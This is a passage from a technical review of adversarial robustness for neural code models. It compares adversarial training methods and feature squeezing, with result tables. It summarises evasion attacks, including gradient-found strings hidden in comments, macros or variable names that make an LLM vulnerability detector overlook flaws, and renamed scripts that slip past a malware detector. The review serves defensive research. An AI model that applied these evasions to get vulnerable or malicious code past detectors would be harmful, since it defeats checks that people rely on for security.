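$$\alpha \, J(\theta, c, y) + (1-\alpha) \max_{q \in Q^k} J(\theta, q(c), y)$$

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained this way with $\alpha = 0.4$. The table applies each recipe to the example, with $\alpha = 0.4$ in the last row and $\alpha = 0.5$ for composite loss.

| Recipe | Versions in the loss | Loss | When the search runs |
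|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mixing | `sushu` and `maxindex`, as separate programs | 0.1 and 2.0 | Once, before the new model trains |
| Composite loss | `sushu` and `maxindex`, as a pair | 1.05 | Usually at every step |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | `maxindex`, after normal training on `sushu` | 2.0 | Once, after normal training |
| Min-max | The worst version, `maxindex` | 2.0 | Repeatedly |
| Min-max with composite loss | `sushu` and the worst version | 1.24 | Repeatedly |

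### How a fixed set of examples goes stale

An adversarial example exploits a weakness in a particular set of weights. Training changes the weights, and fixing one weakness can create another.

Suppose a single weight $w$, which training can set anywhere from 0 to 1, controls how the model responds to the two new names. The loss is $2 - w$ for `maxindex` and $1 + w$ for `total`. Training starts at $w = 0$, which gives the losses in the first table.

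| $w$ | Loss for `maxindex` | Loss for `total` | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the only stored example is the `maxindex` version, training keeps raising $w$ until it reaches 1. By then, the stored example has lost much of its effect, but `total` has become as damaging as `maxindex` was at the start. The defence would appear to work against a static attack that reused the `maxindex` version, but an attacker who searched again would find `total`. If training instead repeats the search after every update, the search switches to `total` once $w$ passes 0.5. The weight then hovers around 0.5, where the worst loss is 1.5.

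The example exaggerates the problem because its model has only one weight, so any gain on one name is a loss on the other. A real network has millions of weights and can often improve on both. Storing both names would also solve the problem in the example, but a real vocabulary has thousands of names, and nobody knows in advance which ones will fool the network after its next update.

### What the comparison of recipes found

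Li and colleagues tested the recipes on two tasks, using code2seq for code summarisation and a neural model by Abuhamad and colleagues for authorship attribution. The Abuhamad model was already known to be easy to fool. In 2019, Quiring and colleagues searched for sequences of semantics-preserving transformations that hide a programmer's style. Their attacks misled attribution models in 99% of cases, and got the Abuhamad model to attribute code to a programmer of their choice in 81.3%.

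In their review, Chen and colleagues report which choices worked better in the comparison but not the scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

Adversarial examples in the training data contributed much more to robustness than programs that were merely perturbed. Similarly, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that random adversarial training, which picks the most harmful transformation, generally protected their models better than plain data augmentation, although its more varied examples may explain part of the difference.

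The final model's robustness also correlated strongly with the kinds of transformation used to make the adversarial examples. Li and colleagues recommend using many kinds to cover the attacks the model may face.

The performance of the min-max methods depended on how many times they regenerated the edited programs during training, as would be expected if older examples become less effective as the model changes. Li and colleagues suggest accepting longer training in exchange for more robustness.

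No single way of choosing the edited programs was best on both tasks. Picking the version with the highest loss did better on one, and perturbing the input did better on the other. Composite loss was generally more effective than ordinary loss. For robustness, however, it worked better only with the min-max methods, while ordinary loss worked better with the methods that enlarge the training set. One possible reason is that an enlarged training set already includes the original programs, whereas pure min-max training mostly drops them.

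Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a trained model, which shortened training. The resulting model was more robust than one trained with composite loss and about as robust as one trained with direct mixing. Training beyond a few epochs brought no improvement. Fine-tuning is therefore the natural first choice for a team that already has a working model.

These rankings come from two models, both older than CodeBERT. The same training methods may work differently on a model that has already learned from millions of programs.

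### Retraining on MHM's examples

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used direct mixing to defend ASTNN and the token-based LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the two classifiers they had attacked with MHM. Both models sort C and C++ programs by which of the 104 Open Judge exercises each one solves. Before training, the researchers deleted comments and replaced every string and number with a placeholder, so identifiers were the main clue to a program's purpose that the programmer had chosen freely.

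The researchers ran MHM on programs from the training set until they had 2,000 adversarial examples, about 5% of the size of the training set. They added these to the original programs and trained new models from scratch with the same settings. They then ran MHM again on the new models, so the success rates below come from a new search rather than a fixed set of adversarial examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
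|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal training | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| LSTM, direct mixing | 94.0% | 46.4% |
| ASTNN, normal training | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| ASTNN, direct mixing | 98.1% | 54.7% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed for ASTNN and rose slightly for the LSTM, so the attack's lower success rates are not due to the models getting fewer programs right before the attack. Multiplying clean accuracy by robustness gives the share of all test programs that a model should still get right under attack. This share rose from about 27% to 50% for the LSTM and from about 8% to 44% for ASTNN. These are large improvements for 2,000 extra programs, but the attack still succeeded about half the time.

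Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of adversarial examples between 1,000 and 3,000. Beyond a certain point, adding more made the models more robust but less accurate on unmodified programs. They settled on 2,000 as a compromise.

They explain the improvement with a distinction from image recognition between useful and robust features. Take a classifier that only has to decide whether a program $x$ solves the prime-number exercise, with $y = 1$ for yes and $y = -1$ for no. A feature $f$ turns the program into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

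$$\mathbb{E}\,[\, y \cdot f(x) \,] \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a positive threshold. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the program contains the name `sushu` and $-1$ if it does not. If this agrees with the label for 90% of programs, the average is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the feature is useful.

A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted edit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \inf_{x' \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x') \right] \ge \gamma$$

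Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted edits of $x$, $\inf$ is the lowest value over that set, and $\gamma$ is another positive threshold. An attacker can rename `sushu` in a program about primes and give the name `sushu` to a variable in any other program. The product is then $-1$ every time, so the feature is useful but not robust. Renaming cannot change the usefulness of a feature such as "computes a remainder inside a loop".

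When a training set contains programs about primes in which `sushu` has become `maxindex`, the name predicts the label less well, which encourages the model to rely on the loop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correlation between names and labels is broken and that names are no longer useful to the retrained model. Their results contradict the second conclusion. MHM changes only names, so each successful attack on a retrained model shows that the prediction still depended on them. This is unsurprising, because 2,000 adversarial examples, if spread evenly over the 104 exercises, come to about 19 per exercise, alongside about 370 original programs in which the usual names are still a good clue.

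Zhang and colleagues also tested the retrained models only against the attack that supplied the training examples. They suggest structural edits, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, as future work. Their results don't show whether training on renamed programs helps against those edits.

### Adding new examples during training

CARROT, which Zhang published with other colleagues in 2022, deals with stale examples by periodically rerunning its own white-box attack during training and adding the new adversarial examples to the training set. This is a compromise between direct mixing and min-max training. The new examples are generated against the current model, but the old ones stay in the training set, which should help prevent earlier weaknesses from returning.

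The CARROT experiment was broader than the MHM experiment. Its attack targeted seven models, including LSTM, ASTNN and CodeBERT, on functionality classification, clone detection, and defect or vulnerability prediction. Chen and colleagues report that CARROT's training made models 5.3 times as robust on average, a clearly larger improvement than training with MHM.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the starting point. In the MHM experiment, ASTNN's robustness rose from 7.9% to 45.3%, which is 5.7 times as high. The LSTM's rose from 28.7% to 53.6%, only 1.9 times as high, but the LSTM still ended up more robust. An average of 5.3 could therefore describe models that withstand most attacks or models that started close to zero and still fail often. The review also does not specify which attack produced the figure. If it was CARROT's, a model trained on CARROT's examples had an advantage over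 one trained on MHM's.

RoPGen, another defence from 2022, bases its training examples on the attacker's goals. It protects authorship attribution, where an attacker may want either to imitate a particular programmer, who could then be wrongly blamed, or just to hide their own identity. RoPGen adds programs made by automated versions of both attacks to the training data, and it perturbs the network's gradients during training so that the model learns more varied representations. The RoPGen paper reports that the defence reduced the success rate of imitation (targeted) attacks by 22.8% on average and that of hiding (untargeted) attacks by 41.0%.

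### The theory behind training on the worst program

Most of this work justifies adversarial training with experiments. In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) try to give it a theoretical foundation for discrete edits to programs.

Each step of min-max training lowers the loss only on the program that currently has the highest loss. Another program could then take its place, so a theory is needed to establish whether the step also lowers the worst-case loss.

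In work on images, the usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a general result about the gradient of a maximum. It applies to programs as well. Assume that the set of permitted edits $Q^k$ is finite, that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and that one edit sequence $q^*$ gives a strictly higher loss than any that produces a different program. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{q \in Q^k} J(\theta, q(c), y) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta, q^*(c), y)$$

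Training needs the gradient on the left side and computes the one on the right. The earlier example with a single weight shows why they are equal. At $w = 0$, `maxindex` has a loss of 2.0 and `total` has a loss of 1.0. `maxindex` remains the name with the highest loss for every $w$ below 0.5, so over that range the worst-case loss is the same function as the loss on `maxindex` and has the same gradient. A finite vocabulary and a limit on the number of edits make the set of edited programs finite, so the discreteness of code is not an obstacle to this part of the argument.

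The assumption that there is a single worst program can fail. At $w = 0.5$, the names `total` and `maxindex` give the same loss. Raising $w$ increases the loss on `total` and lowering it increases the loss on `maxindex`, so a step that reduces the loss on one name increases the worst-case loss by increasing the loss on the other.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem requires the search to find the true worst program. Suppose that at $w = 0.2$ the search misses `maxindex`, which has a loss of 1.8, and returns `total`, with a loss of 1.2. Training then lowers $w$ to reduce the loss on `total`, and the worst-case loss rises towards 2.0. The theorem does not limit the harm from such a miss. It also does not guarantee that many small steps lead to a low worst-case loss, or that a model robust on its training programs will be robust on new programs or against transformations outside $Q^k$.

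For their experiments, Gao and colleagues built a new attack, DaK, which has three parts. The Destroyer rewrites the program with semantics-preserving transformations to weaken the features that support the correct prediction. The Finder examines programs that the model assigns to the label the attacker wants and picks out the features that most influence those predictions. The Merger inserts these features into the target program. CODA similarly borrows from correctly classified programs of another class.

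They tested DaK on code2vec, the graph network GGNN and CodeBERT, and report that it was more effective than earlier attacks, including DAMP, on models with and without defences. Their version of adversarial training made every model they evaluated more robust to both DaK and earlier attacks, and it improved robustness more than competing defences did. Testing against other researchers' attacks is a stronger check than the one Zhang and colleagues made in 2020, when they used MHM both to generate the training examples and to test the result.

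## Adversarial training of pre-trained code models

Many of the models in the retraining experiments so far started from random weights. A team that uses CodeBERT starts from a pre-trained transformer and fine-tunes it on labelled programs for one task. (A transformer is a network that updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens.)

Subword tokenization makes the search for harmful edits harder. Code2vec stores whole names, so DAMP only has to replace one vocabulary entry with another. CodeBERT splits uncommon names into subwords, so a search has to choose several subwords together, and a new name with fewer subwords shifts every token after it.

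The search also takes more compute, because every candidate name requires a run of the whole network. At ALERT's rate of about 1,900 queries per program, attacking each of the 21,000 training functions in a common vulnerability dataset once would take about 40 million runs, and the resulting examples would start to become outdated as soon as training resumed.

### SPACE

SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings) avoids the search over names. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, perturb the vectors that the network looks up for each token, where gradient steps work as they do for images. The objective is

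$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim D} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} J(\theta, \phi(c) + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\phi(c)$ is the table of token vectors for program $c$, and the perturbation $\delta$ is a table of the same shape. The Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ limits this norm.

SPACE perturbs only identifiers, since changing the vector of a keyword could amount to changing what the program does. It also gives every occurrence of an identifier the same perturbation, as a rename would. For each batch of programs, the inner loop runs as follows:

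1. Give each identifier $i$ a perturbation $\delta_i$ with one row per subword, and set it to zero.
2. Copy the rows of $\delta_i$ to every place where the identifier occurs, and add them to the token vectors there.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards. The backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient $g_i$ for each perturbation. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
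4. Move each perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, $\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon(\delta_i + \eta \, g_i / \|g_i\|_F)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks the result if its norm exceeds $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ passes, then update the weights once with the total.

Li, Wu and Zhao used $K = 3$. The perturbations are zero in the first pass, so a third of each weight update comes from the unmodified program. Fine-tuning takes roughly three times as many passes as usual. For 21,000 functions and five epochs, that is 315,000 passes, a small fraction of the number ALERT would need to attack each function once.

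The drawback of this faster method is that the perturbed vector need not belong to any name. Suppose that token vectors had only two entries, with `array` at (1.0, 0.0), `list` at (0.8, 0.6) and `ttypes` at (−0.5, 0.9), and that $\epsilon$ were 0.2. SPACE might move `array` to (0.88, 0.16). No token has that vector, and the nearest one is still `array`, so the perturbation corresponds to no rename. SPACE could not reach `ttypes`, the name that fooled code2vec, because it is about 1.7 away from `array`. SPACE also keeps the number of subwords fixed, so it cannot represent a rename from `index2dict`, which has three, to `x`. Training on such inputs helps against real attacks only if a model that tolerates small changes to each name's vector also relies less on names in general.

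Attacks with real names suggest that it does, to a degree. The table gives results for GraphCodeBERT on C functions that security researchers had labelled as vulnerable or not. (The paper calls the dataset Defects4J, but the data it describes are Devign's.)

| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM success rate | ALERT success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Data augmentation | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
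| Gradient steps on all tokens | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Random noise on identifiers | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

SPACE lowered the success rates of the ALERT and MHM attacks by about 11 points each and slightly raised clean accuracy. Random noise, when added only to identifiers and kept identical at each occurrence of an identifier, achieved about two thirds of that reduction against ALERT and just under half against MHM. It also did better than gradient steps on all tokens, so matching the perturbation to the structure of code mattered more here than finding the direction that most increases the loss.

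Two thirds of ALERT's attacks still succeeded. Together, the accuracy and attack success rate imply that on this binary classification task, GraphCodeBERT would classify about 15% of all test functions correctly under attack after normal fine-tuning and 23% after SPACE.

Li, Wu and Zhao also tested code search in six languages and question answering about code. They prepared fixed test sets for these tasks because MHM and ALERT need class probabilities. The test sets used the three transformations that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found most damaging. The measure for search was mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the correct program always comes first and 50 when it always comes second.

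| Task and model | Normal, clean / attacked | SPACE, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Code search, CodeBERT | 69.3 / 63.8 | 70.2 / 68.3 |
| Code search, GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 / 64.7 | 72.4 / 70.3 |
| Python questions, GraphCodeBERT (F1) | 33.5 / 28.6 | 35.3 / 31.7 |
| Java questions, GraphCodeBERT (F1) | 30.2 / 26.4 | 32.0 / 29.3 |

In code search, SPACE removed about two thirds of the damage done by the edits. This test is weaker than ALERT because the edits do not adapt to the model. All the results come from single runs with one random seed. This matters most for the gains on clean code, because two points of accuracy on 2,700 test functions is about 56 functions. CodeBERT's clean accuracy on the same task rose by more, from 62.08% to 66.01%.

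### RoPGen

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses authorship attribution, where the attacker can change much more than names. It lists 23 attributes of coding style that a tool can alter without changing the program's behaviour, such as the naming convention, where local variables are declared, whether loops use `for` or `while`, and how deeply a function nests its blocks.

The list makes two attacks possible without querying the model. In an imitation attack, the tool measures the attributes in the attacker's program and in samples by the target author, then rewrites the program wherever they differ. A hiding attack does the same with some other author's samples, using the number of lines that would have to change to help choose that author. Rewriting a program this way took 1.5 seconds on average. The older attack by Quiring and colleagues, a tree search that repeatedly queries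 the model, took 2,417 seconds per program. Running the tree search on all 1,428 training files of one dataset, one at a time, would take about 40 days.

RoPGen uses both kinds of edit in training. It first rewrites each training program in the styles of the other authors and keeps the true author as the label, so the number of copies per program grows with the number of authors. It then makes a second set with smaller changes. To save time, it reuses the transformation sequences that produced successful adversarial examples, applying each to every training program instead of running a new search.

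The change to the training procedure is that RoPGen trains parts of the network separately. In each round it forms $n$ sub-networks, where sub-network $j$ keeps only the first fraction $w_j$ of the nodes in each layer. The whole network receives the original programs and the imitations $u$, while the sub-networks receive the slightly changed programs $u'$:

$$L = J(\theta, u, v) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} J(\theta_{w_j}, u', v')$$

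Here $v$ and $v'$ are the true authors, and $\theta_{w_j}$ is the part of the weights that sub-network $j$ uses. One experiment used three sub-networks, each with at least 80% of the nodes. The nodes that all three share have to identify the author without the rest, and the summed gradient should push the network towards more varied representations.

DL-CAIS, by Abuhamad and colleagues, combines a recurrent network with a random forest, and PbNN builds on code2vec. Neither model is a pre-trained transformer. The four datasets held C, C++ and Java files by 40 to 204 authors. The table shows the results for 204 Google Code Jam entrants, with the tree search limited to three transformations.

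| Measure | DL-CAIS, normal | DL-CAIS, RoPGen | PbNN, normal | PbNN, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 67.6% |
| Targeted tree search succeeds | 22.2% | 19.4% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| Imitation succeeds | 43.9% | 3.4% | 36.8% | 6.3% |
| Untargeted tree search succeeds | 87.7% | 58.3% | 81.3% | 60.0% |
| Hiding succeeds | 94.8% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 35.0% |

Li, Chen and colleagues report average reductions for targeted and untargeted attacks, but the reductions varied widely between individual attacks. Across all models and datasets, the success rate fell by about 50 percentage points for hiding attacks and about 22 for untargeted tree searches. RoPGen had trained on the output of the same rewriting tool that carried out the hiding attacks, so the 50-point drop is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who rewrites code differently. When the tree search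 could use five transformations instead of three, its untargeted success rate against the defended DL-CAIS rose to 66.6%.

RoPGen raised DL-CAIS's clean accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over the four datasets but lowered PbNN's by 6.5. The largest drop, 17.2 points, is in the table above.

Most of the protection came from the extra programs. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed the sub-networks and trained DL-CAIS normally on the same data, the success rate of hiding rose only from 15.0% to 15.4%, and that of the untargeted tree search from 58.3% to 62.7%. They also tried min-max training limited to one style change per program, but hiding still succeeded 94.2% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found that training on single edits also helped against five edits, but an imitation can change many more attributes at once.

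PbNN's training time rose from 65.5 seconds to 5,876, about 90 times as long, while classifying a program took almost the same time as before. That increase is tolerable for a model that trains in a minute, but it would be a serious obstacle for a code LLM (a large language model trained on code), whose fine-tuning can occupy several data-centre processors. SPACE scales better because it triples training time, but it covers only identifiers. The two papers use different models, tasks and attacks, so their scores cannot be used to rank the methods. A later study of random renaming tests both methods side by side.

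### CLAWSAT

Fine-tuning can also undo robustness that a model acquired earlier. In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) tried to build robustness into pre-training and then preserve it.

Their pre-training uses contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network turns each program into a vector $z$ and learns to place two versions of the same program close together and different programs far apart. For programs $c_1$ and $c_2$ that are versions of each other, the loss in one direction is

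$$\ell(c_1, c_2) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2)/T)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_k)/T)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other programs in the batch, including $c_2$, and the constant $T$ controls how sharply the loss separates near from far. With $T = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 between the two versions and 0.1 with a single unrelated program, the loss is about 0.18. If an edit lowers the first similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.51.

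ContraCode, an earlier method, makes the second version with random edits. CLAW, the pre-training half of CLAWSAT, adds a third version, which it obtains by using gradients to find the edit that moves the program's vector furthest:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(c, t_{\text{rand}}(c)) + \ell(t_{\text{rand}}(c), t_{\text{adv}}(c))\right], \qquad t_{\text{adv}}(c) = \arg\max_{c'} \ell(c, c')$$

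The edits are real ones: renaming variables, parameters and fields, replacing Boolean constants, and inserting print statements or dead code.

Jia and colleagues first froze the pre-trained weights and trained only the part that writes Python summaries. Under attack, CLAW scored an F1 of 19.05, compared with 15.47 for ContraCode, with no difference on clean code. When they fine-tuned all the weights normally, CLAW's lead shrank to one point (29.97 against 28.97). When they trained against attacks on every batch, the lead almost disappeared.

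Their remedy is staggered adversarial training. In each epoch the model trains on the clean programs. Every $\tau$ epochs, an additional pass attacks each batch and trains the model on the edited programs. The best schedule was $\tau = 1$, which alternates clean and adversarial passes. Each cell in the table gives F1 on clean programs, followed by F1 under a white-box attack on one place in the program.

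| Training | Summaries, Python | Summaries, Java | Completion, Python | Clone detection, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no pre-training | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 53.9 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| Same, adversarial in every batch | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 66.1 / 65.8 |
| ContraCode, normal fine-tuning | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.3 / 68.9 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 69.5 / 69.1 |
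| CLAW, adversarial in every batch | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 | 57.4 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 69.0 |
| CLAWSAT (CLAW, staggered) | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 69.7 / 69.3 |

CLAWSAT had the highest average score over five runs in every column. Most of the gain came from the staggered schedule. Adding it to ContraCode raised F1 under attack on Python summaries by 10.8 points, and replacing ContraCode with CLAW added only another 0.9. A team with a pre-trained model could therefore try the schedule without repeating the pre-training.

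CLAWSAT's gain on clean summaries was large in Python but not in Java, where it beat ContraCode by 0.4 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also saw larger gains on clean data in Python with a similar recurrent model. The edited programs may simply have served as extra training data in Python.

A stronger attack that targeted five places at once lowered CLAWSAT's F1 on Python summaries from 40.7 to 38.1 and ContraCode's from 29.0 to 25.1. The choice of training edits made more difference. A model trained only on insertions, in both pre-training and fine-tuning, scored 35.2 under attack, compared with 40.4 when fine-tuning used replacements such as renames instead.

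These figures come from two-layer recurrent networks that Jia and colleagues pre-trained themselves. They repeated the Python summary test on a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers, but did not test CodeBERT. On the transformer, CLAWSAT reached an F1 of 35.5 under attack and 36.4 on clean inputs, compared with 30.1 and 32.6 for supervised training.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of code LLMs

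The most recent models in the results above are SPACE's two. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model about 64 times the size of CodeBERT. Its attack uses gradients to find a string that makes the model overlook vulnerabilities in many different programs. It then places the string where it won't change the program's behaviour, such as in a comment, an unused macro, a block that the compiler skips, or a variable name.

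The researchers retrained the model for three epochs on successful attacks from five kinds of carrier, using two H100 processors. They used LoRA, which saves memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training small additional matrices. Someone still has to run the attack to get the training examples. The researchers then optimised new strings against the retrained model.

The defence suppressed attacks through comments, macros and skipped blocks. Attacks through variable names, however, succeeded substantially more often than before, which a test using only comments and macros would have missed. The share of vulnerable programs that the model detected in unmodified code also fell by 6.3 percentage points. The results may differ by attack type because a model can learn to ignore text that never executes, but cannot ignore variable names without losing information it uses. The paper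 itself suggests that fine-tuning moved the decision boundary and made the model more sensitive to names.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, ran a much larger fine-tuning experiment, with 198 models derived from six code LLMs. They perturbed the English instructions for writing a program with typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences, without searching for the most damaging version. Training on such data usually reduced the drop in performance under perturbation by about 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 1% to 3%, compared with fine-tuning on clean data. The results support data augmentation for noisy instructions, but the experiment did not test edits to programs. *Vulnerable Code Search* fine-tunes a search model, CodeT5+, on edited programs, but tests it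 only against static attacks.

### How far edits still mislead current models

Making models larger has not solved the problem. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), which tests models that repair faulty programs, larger models often lost more performance than smaller ones from the same family. Renaming local variables did the most damage, reducing by 50.5% to 57.31% the share of bugs for which at least one of ten proposed repairs worked. However, the models named in the paper's results, CodeT5 and PLBART, date from 2021.

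Pre-trained models do seem harder to attack than older designs. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, attacks on PbNN succeeded 42.18% of the time, more often than on any fully fine-tuned language model in the study. PbNN was therefore unusually weak before RoPGen improved it, and a fine-tuned CodeBERT would have less to gain.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) cover the newest models in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*. They gave 14 models short Python functions and asked what each function returns for a given input. In one set of variants, they replaced every identifier with a common name from popular Python projects. In the other, they swapped operands or blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted dead code. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

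| Model | Original | Structural edits | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 57.87% | 66.13% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% | 61.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88% | 34.55% | 34.63% |

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly unaffected by renaming, while GPT-5.2 lost more than 23 points. Names cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's drop, because its accuracy also fell when Spiess and colleagues left the program and input unchanged and only added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt. It went from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost as low as after renaming. The benchmark is public, so GPT-5.2 may have recognised the questions in their original form, in which case about 76% would be closer to its real ability. Spiess and colleagues instead suggest that the smaller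 GPT-5 Nano generalises better because of how OpenAI compressed it, but they could not check this.

Nobody searched for the edits that would hurt these models most, so Gemini 3 Pro's small losses do not show how it would fare against MHM or ALERT. The task also differs from classification. A model that follows the computation step by step barely needs names to work out a return value, but it may still rely on them to judge whether a function is vulnerable. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since.

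Fine-tuning a current model for a narrow security task can bring the weakness back. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines Foundation-Sec, a security model derived from Llama, as a detector of malicious PowerShell scripts. In some cases, fine-tuning had reversed the effect of a suspicious command, so that its presence made the model less likely to label a script malicious, because the model had learned to judge such scripts by the surrounding code. Rewritten scripts with the same behaviour could then evade detection, even though accuracy on ordinary held-out scripts looked fine.

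Outside researchers cannot apply SPACE or CLAWSAT to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, since both methods need the model's weights. Only the developer can decide to train these models adversarially, and customers can only test the result. They should test the complete product, because *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) finds that the robustness ranking of models can change with the coding agent they run in.

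## Feature squeezing and its translation to code

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, and each change requires a new search for harmful edits. Feature squeezing simplifies the input instead. Xu, Evans and Qi introduced the method for images in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They argued that an image holds far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to cause an error. A squeezer removes some of the detail, so that many different images become identical before they reach the model.

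### Squeezing an image

A greyscale image usually stores each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 shades. If a shade $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this formula reduces it to $i$ bits:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

Suppose an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.10 to 0.40. With $i = 1$, only black and white remain, and both 0.10 and 0.40 round to 0, so the attacker's change disappears. With $i = 2$, the available shades are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The original pixel still becomes 0, but the altered one becomes 1/3 because $3 \times 0.40 = 1.2$ rounds to 1, so the two pixels still differ after squeezing.

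Reducing the number of shades does little against an attacker who turns a few pixels from black to white. For these attacks, Xu and colleagues used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a window of four pixels holds the shades 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the middle values are 0.1 and 0.2. Their method uses the larger, so the pixel the attacker turned white becomes 0.2.

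### Correcting an input and detecting an attack

A squeezer can correct an input: the model classifies the squeezed image, and the system returns that answer. It can also detect an attack. The model then classifies both the original and the squeezed image, and the system compares the two lists of class probabilities, $g(x)$ and $g(s(x))$:

$$\text{score} = \lVert g(x) - g(s(x)) \rVert_1 = \sum_j \left| g_j(x) - g_j(s(x)) \right|$$

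The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the model assigns probability 1 to a different class each time. The example below uses invented probabilities for a three-class classifier.

| Image | Prediction before squeezing | Prediction after squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Attacked | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.60 |

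The system accepts the first image and rejects the second at a threshold of 1.14, which is close to the one Xu and colleagues used for small colour photographs. They set each threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of unmodified images scored above it. This method requires no adversarial examples. To cover several kinds of attack, they ran two or three squeezers and used the highest score.

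They tested both uses on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). The correction columns show accuracy without and with a single squeezer, which reduces each pixel to one bit for MNIST and applies median smoothing for the other two. Accuracy under attack is an average over nine to eleven attacks.

| Dataset | Correction: clean accuracy | Correction: accuracy under attack | Detection: attacks caught | Detection: false alarms |
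|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.43% → 99.33% | 13.00% → 62.70% | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 89.29% | 2.27% → 77.27% | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 69.70% → 65.40% | 2.78% → 68.11% | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These were static attacks, and He and colleagues later defeated one version of the detector with an attack designed around it. Xu and colleagues advised against relying on correction alone. With one-bit shades, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but squeezing turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The detector should catch this, because the model's predictions for the grey image and the squeezed one will differ sharply.

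### Squeezing a program

Papers on code usually call this kind of simplification "normalisation". The following Java method adds up an array. The model has to predict the method's name, so `f` stands in for it.

```java
int f(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

An attacker renames the parameter, adds an unused variable and changes the loop and the layout:

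```java
int f(int[] ttypes) {
    int upperhexdigits; int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < ttypes.length) { sum += ttypes[i]; i++; } // fast
    return sum;
}
```

Four steps bring both versions to the same text:

1. Parse the program and print it again in one standard layout without comments. This removes `// fast` and the attacker's line breaks.
2. Delete declarations of variables that the program never uses. This removes `upperhexdigits`.
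3. Turn each `for` loop into a `while` loop by moving the starting statement in front of the loop and the update to the end of its body. (A `continue` statement in the body would skip the update, so the tool must treat that case separately.)
4. Rename the variables `v0`, `v1` and so on, in order of first appearance.

The result is the canonical form of both programs:

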